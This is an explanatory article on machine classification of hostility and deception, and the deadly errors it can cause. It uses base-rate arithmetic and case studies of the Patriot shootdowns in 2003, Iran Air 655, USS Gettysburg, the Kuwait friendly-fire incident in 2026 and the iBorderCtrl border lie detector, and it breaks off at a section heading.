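# Machine judgement of hostile intent and trustworthiness, and the lethal errors it can cause

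## How machines classify people and objects as hostile

Armed forces, border agencies and police use software to help them decide whether a person, vehicle, aircraft or building is a threat. When the software makes an error that nobody catches, it can lead to wrongful targeting, which is the use of force against a person or object mistaken for a lawful target.

Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve but do not fire weapons themselves. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when engineers relied on complex decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from data. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran among those in which armies have used AI to pick out targets.

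Machines identify threats using a classifier, which is software that assigns an input to a category, such as hostile or not hostile. A spam filter does the same with email. The classifier has to infer hostility because no sensor records it directly. A camera records light, a radar records position and speed, and a phone network records which handset connected to which mast. Some inferences from this data take many more steps than others.

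### Object, identity, side and intent

A sentry deciding whether an approaching vehicle is a threat must work out what it is, who is driving it, which side the driver is on, and what the driver means to do. Machines use different software for each of these judgements, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

Recognising an object is the most direct form of classification. Most of the features that identify a truck are visible in the picture, and someone can often inspect the object afterwards. That gives developers ground truth, the correct answer against which they score a classification.

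Machines identify a person by comparing new data with a record. Face recognition compares a new image with stored ones. Clearview AI, which has offered its system to Ukraine, says it has collected 10 billion images, though Wood and colleagues consider the system's reliability unclear. Other systems identify people by their phones, which are weaker evidence of identity because people lend and sell them.

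Nobody can directly observe membership of an armed group, so software has to rely on a proxy, meaning an observable sign of membership. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes proxies from the features that make someone a lawful target. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that. In a conventional war, the uniform is such a reliable proxy that the difference hardly matters.

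Where fighters dress like everyone else, no single proxy is enough to identify them, so analysts combine many weak ones, such as contacts, movements and phone habits. Wolf illustrates this with invented numbers. Of the people who show all ten proxies in a set, 90% might be fighters. The share might be 75% or 80% for those who show nine, depending on which is missing, and 70% for those who show eight.

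Intent is even harder to observe, because it concerns something that has not happened yet. An aircraft heading for a base may be attacking it, lost, or coming in to land. Software can search intercepted messages for signs of hostile intent, as does a Palantir platform that Wood and colleagues describe, but the words of a message are again only a proxy. If an army kills a man because it expected him to attack, nobody finds out whether he would have. The "correct answers" that developers use to train and test such software may therefore be only someone's earlier suspicions.

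### From a score to a label

To train a classifier, developers collect past cases in which they know (or think they know) the answer, and describe each case by numbers, its features. A training program then adjusts a weight for each feature until the weighted sums separate the hostile cases from the rest as well as possible. In logistic regression, a simple method that Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains with a spam filter, the software adds up

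$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$

where the $x$'s are features, the $w$'s are weights and $b$ is a constant. It then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$

A neural network may have millions of weights and do a far more complicated calculation, but it usually also produces a score. People read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance, which is right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match its actual accuracy.

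To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as a positive. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted attack that draws on technology now in military use, an army rates residents from 1 to 10 and classifies everyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing force. An analyst then reviews a man rated seven but not his neighbour rated six, even though the two may differ by only a few phone calls.

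The data do not determine that the threshold should be seven. A lower threshold flags more fighters but also more civilians, and a higher one flags fewer of both. Wolf imagines a strict rule that flags only people who show every proxy. Of the people it flags, 99% are fighters, but it misses half of all fighters because their habits vary. A commander who finds that unacceptable will relax the rule, which will put more civilians in danger.

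### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier with two categories, threat and harmless, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless person or object that it classifies as a threat, and a false negative is a real threat that it classifies as harmless.

Suppose an army screens a million people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. The base rate, the share of real threats in the population, is therefore 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That 1% is the false positive rate: the share of all harmless cases that the software classifies as threats. Statisticians set out the results in a confusion matrix:

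| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 people flagged, 900 are fighters, or about 8%. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real threats. Bayes' rule gives the same figure without the table:

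$P(\text{fighter}\mid\text{flag}) = \dfrac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{fighter})\,P(\text{fighter})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{fighter})\,P(\text{fighter}) + P(\text{flag}\mid\text{other})\,P(\text{other})}$

$= \dfrac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.083$

A flag from the classifier is informative: it raises the chance that someone is a fighter from one in a thousand to about one in twelve. Most flagged people are still civilians, because there are so many more civilians than fighters that the 1% of civilians it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of fighters it correctly flags.

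The army could also truthfully advertise this classifier as 99% accurate, since it gives the right answer for 989,910 people out of a million. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate, so an accuracy figure alone is close to useless here. Writers also use "false positive rate" for two different quantities, the share of harmless people who are flagged and the share of flagged people who are harmless. Wolf means the second when he gives a rate of 1 in 100 for the strict rule. In the example above, the first is 1 in 100 and the second is about 92 in 100.

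The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for lie detectors. It considers a test of fixed quality, with a threshold that catches half of the liars. Someone who fails has an 81% chance of being a liar if half of the people tested are lying, but a 0.4% chance if one in a thousand is. The Council found that the base rate mattered far more than the threshold or the quality of the test.

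One remedy is to screen fewer people and choose them on other evidence. In a group where one person in ten is a fighter, the classifier in the example would be right about 91% of those it flagged. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because the civilians in such a group are likely to be fighters' relatives, neighbours and colleagues. They share many of the proxies, so the classifier may well flag more than 1% of them.

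Human review is the other remedy. If reviewers reject half of the 9,990 wrong flags and none of the correct ones, 15% of the remaining names belong to fighters. To raise that share to 90%, they would have to reject 99% of the wrong flags.

### Changed conditions and opponents who react

Figures like the 90% detection rate and the 1% false positive rate depend on the people and places in the test, so they can change when the classifier is used elsewhere. A difference between the data on which a system was trained or tested and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. Wolf gives the example of training data in which the fighters mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The software may learn to use ethnicity, or clothing associated with it, as a proxy for being a fighter. If an army then takes the software to a region where the civilians belong to the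 first group, the software will tend to flag them. Human Rights Watch likewise warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a classifier err. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The presence of a goal distinguishes these attacks from distribution shift. Snow may hide a vehicle's outline by chance, but an opponent can search for the classifier's weak spot and exploit it repeatedly until someone notices. Testers can estimate the effect of snow by collecting pictures taken in snow, but they cannot sample an opponent's future tricks in the same way. The average error rate over ordinary inputs also puts no upper limit on the errors a determined opponent can cause.

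Deception of this sort is often lawful. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Fighters who break that rule, or who merely live among civilians, also make the proxies less reliable, because the more they behave like their neighbours, the harder it is to tell the two apart.

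### From sensor to strike

US doctrine divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. By Wolf's account, errors can occur before the first step. Commanders and lawyers decide which classes of people and objects they can lawfully attack, and they might wrongly include a class of civilians. Someone then chooses the proxies and the threshold, and might pick proxies that many civilians share.

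Sensor data are noisy, and records go out of date. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that decision-support systems turn outdated records into target proposals so quickly that there is little time to check them.

A story by Airwars shows how one error can lead to the next. Software that scans satellite images for unusual activity picks out trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text message, which a machine translates as including "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and no translator is on duty. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo, who scores a seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. A drone then films people loading objects that its software labels as large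 boxes or crates, and the analyst concludes they are probably military supplies.

Several pieces of evidence seem to agree, but they are not independent. The message made the decision about the phone's owner urgent, which shortened the review, and an analyst who already expects a launch is more likely to mistake crates for weapons. If the translation was wrong, most of the case against the owner is unsupported. The analyst's readiness to confirm the score is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

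Errors can also arise in finding the person. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform classifies and locates him at a glance, but an army that picks names from a database must then confirm that the person at a given address is the person on the list. If nine in ten people on the list are fighters, and the tracking leads to the right person nine times in ten, then about 81 attacks in 100 reach the fighter they were meant for. The last step, assessment, could reveal the mistake, but not if the assessors take the original label as proof of who died.

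A reviewer can catch a false positive by rechecking the evidence the software used or by finding a fact it did not have. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the software's whole reasoning in the time available, so new facts seem more likely to reveal the error.

### The presumption of civilian status

Under the principle of distinction in *Additional Protocol I*, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires that "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify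 that the target is a military objective.

States disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt", and Norway weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, according to Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023). The United States has not ratified the treaty, and until 2023 its military manual denied that any such presumption existed. The manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Nasu and Watts think this goes further than the treaty does. They also think it is unsettled whether the presumption is part of customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

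A score alone does not settle the matter on any of these readings. The treaty sets no numerical threshold. *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, by Kobi Leins and Helen Durham in Articles of War, quotes guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that makes the standard of doubt depend on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm that a wrong decision would do. A fixed threshold does not adjust for any of these. A score also reflects only the features that went into it, while the duty to verify covers whatever else the attacker could feasibly find out. In the worked example, a flagged person is still eleven times as likely to be harmless as to be a fighter, which counts as doubt on any reading.

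Timing matters too. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and the ICRC has had to consider whether someone can be a protected farmer by day and a lawful target at night. A score built from months of phone records cannot show what the farmer is doing now. (It bears more directly on membership, which matters in wars against armed groups, because the ICRC does not count members of an organised armed group as civilians in such wars.)

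A score can still have some value as evidence. Human judgement is fallible too, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must produce more false positives than people do. A commander weighing doubt should take into account a low error rate measured on the population in question. But Human Rights Watch finds that armies are putting these systems into use before anyone can reliably and independently test them.

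## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

Air-defence crews may have only a minute to decide whether an approaching object is hostile, so they leave much of the classifying to software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system, shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. In both cases the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

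### Flight behaviour and identification friend or foe

A radar measures where an object is, and repeated measurements give its speed, its heading and how fast it is climbing or descending. Patriot's software compares these with stored criteria for different kinds of threat. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the system analyses. These features are only indirect evidence of what the object is, and weaker evidence of what its operator intends.

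The software also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings, describes two of IFF's five modes. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes its replies hard for an enemy to fake.

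A correct encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A missile cannot answer, but neither can a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and airliners do not carry the military codes, so IFF can only identify friends.

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions. On that radar's screen, it appears as a fast object that descends straight towards the radar and sends no reply to identification queries. An aircraft descending towards a nearby base can look much the same if its transponder has failed. The software can then distinguish the two only by finer details, such as the exact speed and steepness of the descent, and only if somebody has set its criteria narrowly enough.

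### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The ground crew had tested its Mode 4 transponder before the engines started and found it satisfactory, and the navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times. But the British board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure in the transponder that the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

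At 2.48 a.m. local time the pilot was descending towards the base. A press account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of accidents involving automated systems, describes a rapid descent from 23,000 feet. The crew of a Patriot battery near the Iraqi border were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply. They fired, and the missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly.

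The UK Ministry of Defence accepted that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reached the same view in its own inquiry, concluding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Other people made most of the decisions that might have saved the Tornado, and some of those decisions came before the war.

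The first of these decisions was the programmers' choice to base the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. This made the criteria very broad, and the Tornado met them as soon as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria, like a low threshold, increase the risk that the system will classify a friendly aircraft as a missile.

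The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which made this crew less likely to question the result. They had practised recognising generic threats, but had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The board judged that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had about a minute to decide, and waiting was risky given what they knew, because a real anti-radiation missile would have reached them in about the same time. (The Cove gives three minutes for the longer interval from classification to destruction, so both figures may be right.)

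The crew also had little other information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They were operating on their own, without a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had had that picture.

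The isolation may also explain why nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's IFF equipment. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but their effect is harder to assess than that of the other factors, because a Mode 1 query would also have gone unanswered if the power failure had disabled every mode of the Tornado's transponder.

Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could not use them without knowing about the failure. The planners had also drawn up the return route without considering the Patriot batteries and their likely arcs of fire. The head of RAF Strike Command afterwards recommended two simple precautions. Every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the cockpit warning should come on for every kind of transponder failure. Either might have alerted the Tornado's crew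 to the failure hours, or at least minutes, before they came within range of the Patriot battery.

### The F/A-18

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriots nearly shot down another F/A-18, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004).

Less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in Iraq but published only a summary of its classified report. The summary attributes the two shootdowns to misclassification, one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a tactical ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second must have been the F/A-18. The summary does not explain how a fighter matched the profile of a ballistic missile, and the Board warned that there was often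 too little data to establish exact causes.

It is also unclear how much the crew could have done. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a misclassification by the system, after which a person approved firing. Approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it sees only the system's label and the track that produced it. The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and, like the British, found that operators had learned to trust the software.

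In a third incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Much like the software, the pilot inferred hostile intent from a proxy, in this case radar tracking. A radar that tracks an aircraft is often about to guide a missile to it.

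### Nine missiles and two aircraft

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so, and no attacking missile did any damage. Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft. Nine of the eleven engagements were therefore against enemy targets, a positive predictive value of roughly 82%.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,500. The two figures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

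The same imbalance weakens the evidence from a missing IFF reply. At an illustrative failure rate of one friendly flight in a thousand, 41 friendly flights would have failed to reply, compared with nine missiles. The true rate may have been higher, because the Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

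One in 20,500 is not a reliable estimate of Patriot's false positive rate. Many flights never came near a Patriot, which would make the true rate higher. Others came within view of several of the 60 or so batteries, and the Board put the possible number of observations in the millions, so the rate per observation was far lower. Most importantly, the figure counts only the wrong classifications that ended in a launch, so it omits any cases where the software labelled an aircraft as a missile but the crew held fire. Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely.

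The overall figure also combines two kinds of alarm with different records. Patriot's role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles. The Board's summary describes only one engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile, and that target was the Tornado, whose crew were killed.

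Crews would need automatic operation against a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to consider each track, and the Board did not conclude that it was a mistake in itself. But Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and the Board thought the system's protocols, displays and software suited those conditions poorly. This is a kind of distribution shift, though the software had not learned from data. People had designed and tuned it for a different war. The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, sharing more data between air-defence systems and giving operators more control.

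### Iran Air 655

Giving operators more control helps only if they judge the situation better than the software does. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming in to attack.

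A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined tapes from the ship's combat system, Aegis, which combines radar tracking with weapons control and records what it measures. The tapes showed an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off, stayed in a civilian air corridor and sent a civilian IFF code. It was passing through about 12,000 feet when the crew launched two missiles. In the last minutes before the launch, however, men in the ship's combat information centre had reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. One operator had also reported a military IFF code, which probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force shared with civilian airlines.

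Fogarty's inquiry attributed the false reports largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The display added to the difficulty because it gave altitude as a number. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive readings within a few minutes, while under fire.

The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot's operators trusted a wrong classification, whereas the passengers of Flight 655 died because a ship's crew misreported correct data. Operators who simply believed their instruments would have spared the airliner but still shot down the Tornado. A rule telling operators to rely more on the machine, or less, would therefore have prevented only one of the two shootdowns. This is partly why psychologists run experiments on when people defer to automated advice.

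### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Some of the weaknesses that investigators found in 2003 were still present two decades later. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for one of the missiles. Both airmen ejected and survived. Gettysburg then fired at a second F/A-18. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

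The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) traces the error to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including a failure to display replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also dropped out repeatedly. It also reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

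The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over without knowing that the IFF system was faulty. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" indicating that they were friendly. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the mission the jets were returning from. In its official statement, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that nobody objected firmly enough.

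Automation also contributed to this shootdown, but differently than in 2003, when Patriot's software classified the Tornado as hostile. According to these accounts, Gettysburg's systems failed to identify the aircraft as friendly, and the crew then judged it hostile. The investigators held the captain responsible because other information available on board was enough to show that the decision to shoot was wrong, but they did not excuse the software. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

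### Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within minutes of one another. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

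The phrase "air defences" at first suggested a ground-based missile battery, and so another failure like the Patriot's. Within two days the leading theory had changed. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the episode who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, from Air Data News, describes preliminary reports that a single aircraft fired three missiles. CENTCOM declined to comment on this while its investigation continued.

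If the reports are right, a pilot probably made the final identification. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, identify the other aircraft by sight. Even an F-15 with its transponder off would not be a legitimate target unless it also showed hostile intent, and "if they're just flying, that's not hostile intent", the former pilot said. It is not known whether the F-15s had their transponders on. The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

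No official finding explains the error. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still relies on CENTCOM's statement from March and gives no cause. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects the shootdown with military AI, but it is commentary. Software may have given the pilot or a ground controller a false warning, or it may have played no part.

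In a later case from the same war, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot survived. Two days later, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The finding is preliminary, and CENTCOM has not yet explained how one American crew came to target another.

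## Automated lie detection at borders

Border agencies have tried to infer dishonesty from the way a traveller's face moves, much as Patriot's software inferred hostile intent from the way an object moved through the air. Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a system that interviewed travellers by webcam and estimated from their faces whether they were lying. It is one of the most direct attempts yet at machine judgement of trustworthiness. The inference is very hard because nobody has found a facial movement that only liars make, though a false positive at a border usually leads to a search or a refusal of entry rather than a death.

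### The avatar interview

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes how iBorderCtrl works. Before the journey, travellers upload a picture of their passport and answer spoken questions from a computer-generated border guard while a webcam films their face. At the border, a human guard scans the traveller's QR code and sees a score out of 100. The human guard makes the final decision, so iBorderCtrl is a decision-support system.

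Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University developed the lie detector, called Silent Talker. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. One group of neural networks finds the head and eyes in each frame of the video. Another determines their state, for example whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The software collects 38 channels of such data and summarises each second of video as 38 numbers. It discards any second in which it cannot find the face and both eyes. A final neural network turns each set of numbers into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

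The score for a whole answer is the average over its usable seconds:

$D_q = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} d_s$

where $d_s$ is the score for one second and $n$ is the number of usable seconds. The developers set two thresholds. An answer that scores −0.05 or less counts as truthful, and one that scores +0.05 or more counts as deceptive. The software labels anything in between "unknown", as it does an answer with no usable seconds.

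Letting a classifier abstain when the evidence is weak is sensible, but this band covers only a twentieth of the scale. The software still classifies an answer averaging 0.06 as a lie, even though that score is very nearly undecided.

### The suitcase experiment

O'Shea and colleagues tested the system on volunteers who packed a suitcase and then answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" and "Where were you born?" The truthful volunteers used their own identities and packed ordinary holiday items. The deceptive ones learned a false identity and the details of an invented relative. An accomplice of the researchers also put a forbidden item in a perfume box in their luggage. The item was seeds, soap powder passed off as drugs, or a test tube that supposedly held an infectious disease. The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a researcher advanced it from one question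 to the next.

The detailed results show that the experiment had 32 volunteers, 17 deceptive and 15 truthful. The Intercept also reports 32 people, and gives an accuracy of 75%, but the abstract gives 30 participants, and *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) repeats that figure. The abstract's figure is probably the number of volunteers used for training, because for each test of the network on new people, the researchers set aside one volunteer from each group and trained it on the other 30.

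They ran nine of these tests. On average, the network classified truthful volunteers correctly 75.55% of the time and deceptive ones 73.66% of the time. The 75% figure therefore describes people who were not in its training data, but it comes from at most 18 people, not 32. Even these people were not wholly new to the system, because the developers had tuned the thresholds by hand on data from the same experiment.

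O'Shea and colleagues also report accuracy of about 96% from a test in which they split the one-second samples at random, so that some of each volunteer's samples were in the training data and others in the test data. Since each volunteer belonged to only one group, a network that had learned to recognise the person could give the right answer without detecting any lie. The fall from 96% to 75% suggests that much of the higher figure came from recognising volunteers.

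The network's accuracy for individual volunteers ranged from 38% to 100% among the truthful and from 10% to 100% among the deceptive. It classified five of the nine deceptive volunteers correctly every time. With nine people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for average accuracy runs from 57% to 94% for the truthful group and from 47% to 100% for the deceptive group. The interval for the deceptive group includes 50%, the accuracy expected from a coin toss.

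Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, think the network was probably overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training data that do not hold for other people. The experiment produced 86,586 one-second samples, but samples from the same person resemble each other, so they provide far less information than the same number of independent observations. The network had 38 inputs but was trained on only 30 people.

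According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, one of those inputs was the person's gender. Seven of the ten women in the experiment were in the deceptive group, compared with ten of the 22 men. Classifying every woman as deceptive and every man as truthful would have been correct for 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might have affected the results and say they needed more training data.

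### An honest traveller at the Hungarian border

The EU tested iBorderCtrl at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A reporter for The Intercept took its lie-detection interview before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered every question honestly. The software classified four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her she needed further checks because of the result, but nobody carried them out.

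One case cannot establish an error rate, and the version used at the border may have differed from the one tested in the laboratory. But four false alarms in 16 answers roughly match the developers' own results from the suitcase experiment, where the network failed to recognise truthfulness about a quarter of the time. At that rate, nearly every honest traveller would have some answers flagged, and the important decision would be how many flagged answers make someone a "medium risk" or "high risk".

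The policeman did not know that the reporter had told the truth. He could have tested her answers directly by searching her luggage or checking her documents. She could not contest the score at the border because the system does not normally show travellers their results. The Intercept obtained hers through a request under European privacy law.

Minkin and Brandner note that the results of the trials have not been published, so the false positive rate among real travellers is unknown. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that even if the laboratory figures held and one traveller in twenty lied, only about 14% of the travellers flagged as lying would be lying.

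### Weak cues and combinations of cues

Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation who studies deception, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible" because there is no evidence that tiny facial movements are an accurate measure of lying. Much of the research supports him. A review of 158 supposed signs of deception, cited by Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, found most of them unreliable. One explanation is that honest people also try to appear honest when the outcome of an interview matters to them. Another review, cited by Minkin and Brandner, found that people without special training correctly distinguish lies from truths 54% of the time.

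The developers agree that no single movement shows that someone is lying. They argue that combinations of movements over a few seconds carry information that the individual movements do not, and that a neural network can find these combinations without a psychological theory.

The argument is sound in principle. Suppose liars and truth-tellers differ on some cue by a fifth of a standard deviation. If there are equal numbers of each and the cue follows a normal distribution, someone who judges by it alone will be right 54% of the time. If there were 38 such cues, all independent of one another, the combined difference would be $0.2\sqrt{38} \approx 1.23$ standard deviations. The best possible rule would then have an accuracy of

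$\Phi(1.23/2) \approx 0.73$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

But real facial movements are not independent. When the left eye blinks, the right eye usually does too, so the second blink adds almost no information. The network also has to learn from examples how much weight to give each combination of movements, and the possible combinations vastly outnumber the 30 people. Worse, a movement that accompanies lying in one person may be an ordinary habit in another.

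There is also a dispute about what the movements mean. Silent Talker's inventors took some of their ideas from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that brief, involuntary expressions can reveal deception. Other psychologists think such expressions indicate suppressed emotion, which an honest but frightened traveller may have plenty of. (O'Shea and colleagues distinguish their "microgestures" from Ekman's microexpressions, and say the system does not depend on any such theory.)

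Minkin and Brandner think a system could be justified without an agreed theory if it were accurate enough, and they take the accuracy of trained people as the standard. They cite a study in which trained parole officers were right 76.7% of the time, slightly more often than Silent Talker in the suitcase experiment. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show which is better.

The United States used people rather than software in a programme called SPOT, under which the Transportation Security Administration trained officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. Officers gave points for each of these proxies and referred passengers whose totals reached a threshold for extra screening. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007.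 It found that people who rely on behavioural signs detect deception no better than chance, or only slightly better, and that referral rates varied widely between officers. An earlier government study had found the officers more effective than random selection, but the auditors considered its data and methods too weak to support that conclusion. They recommended limiting the programme's funding.

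Automating this method would make the judgements more consistent, because software applies the same rule to every passenger, but the signs it relies on would be no more informative.

### Larger tests on words and video

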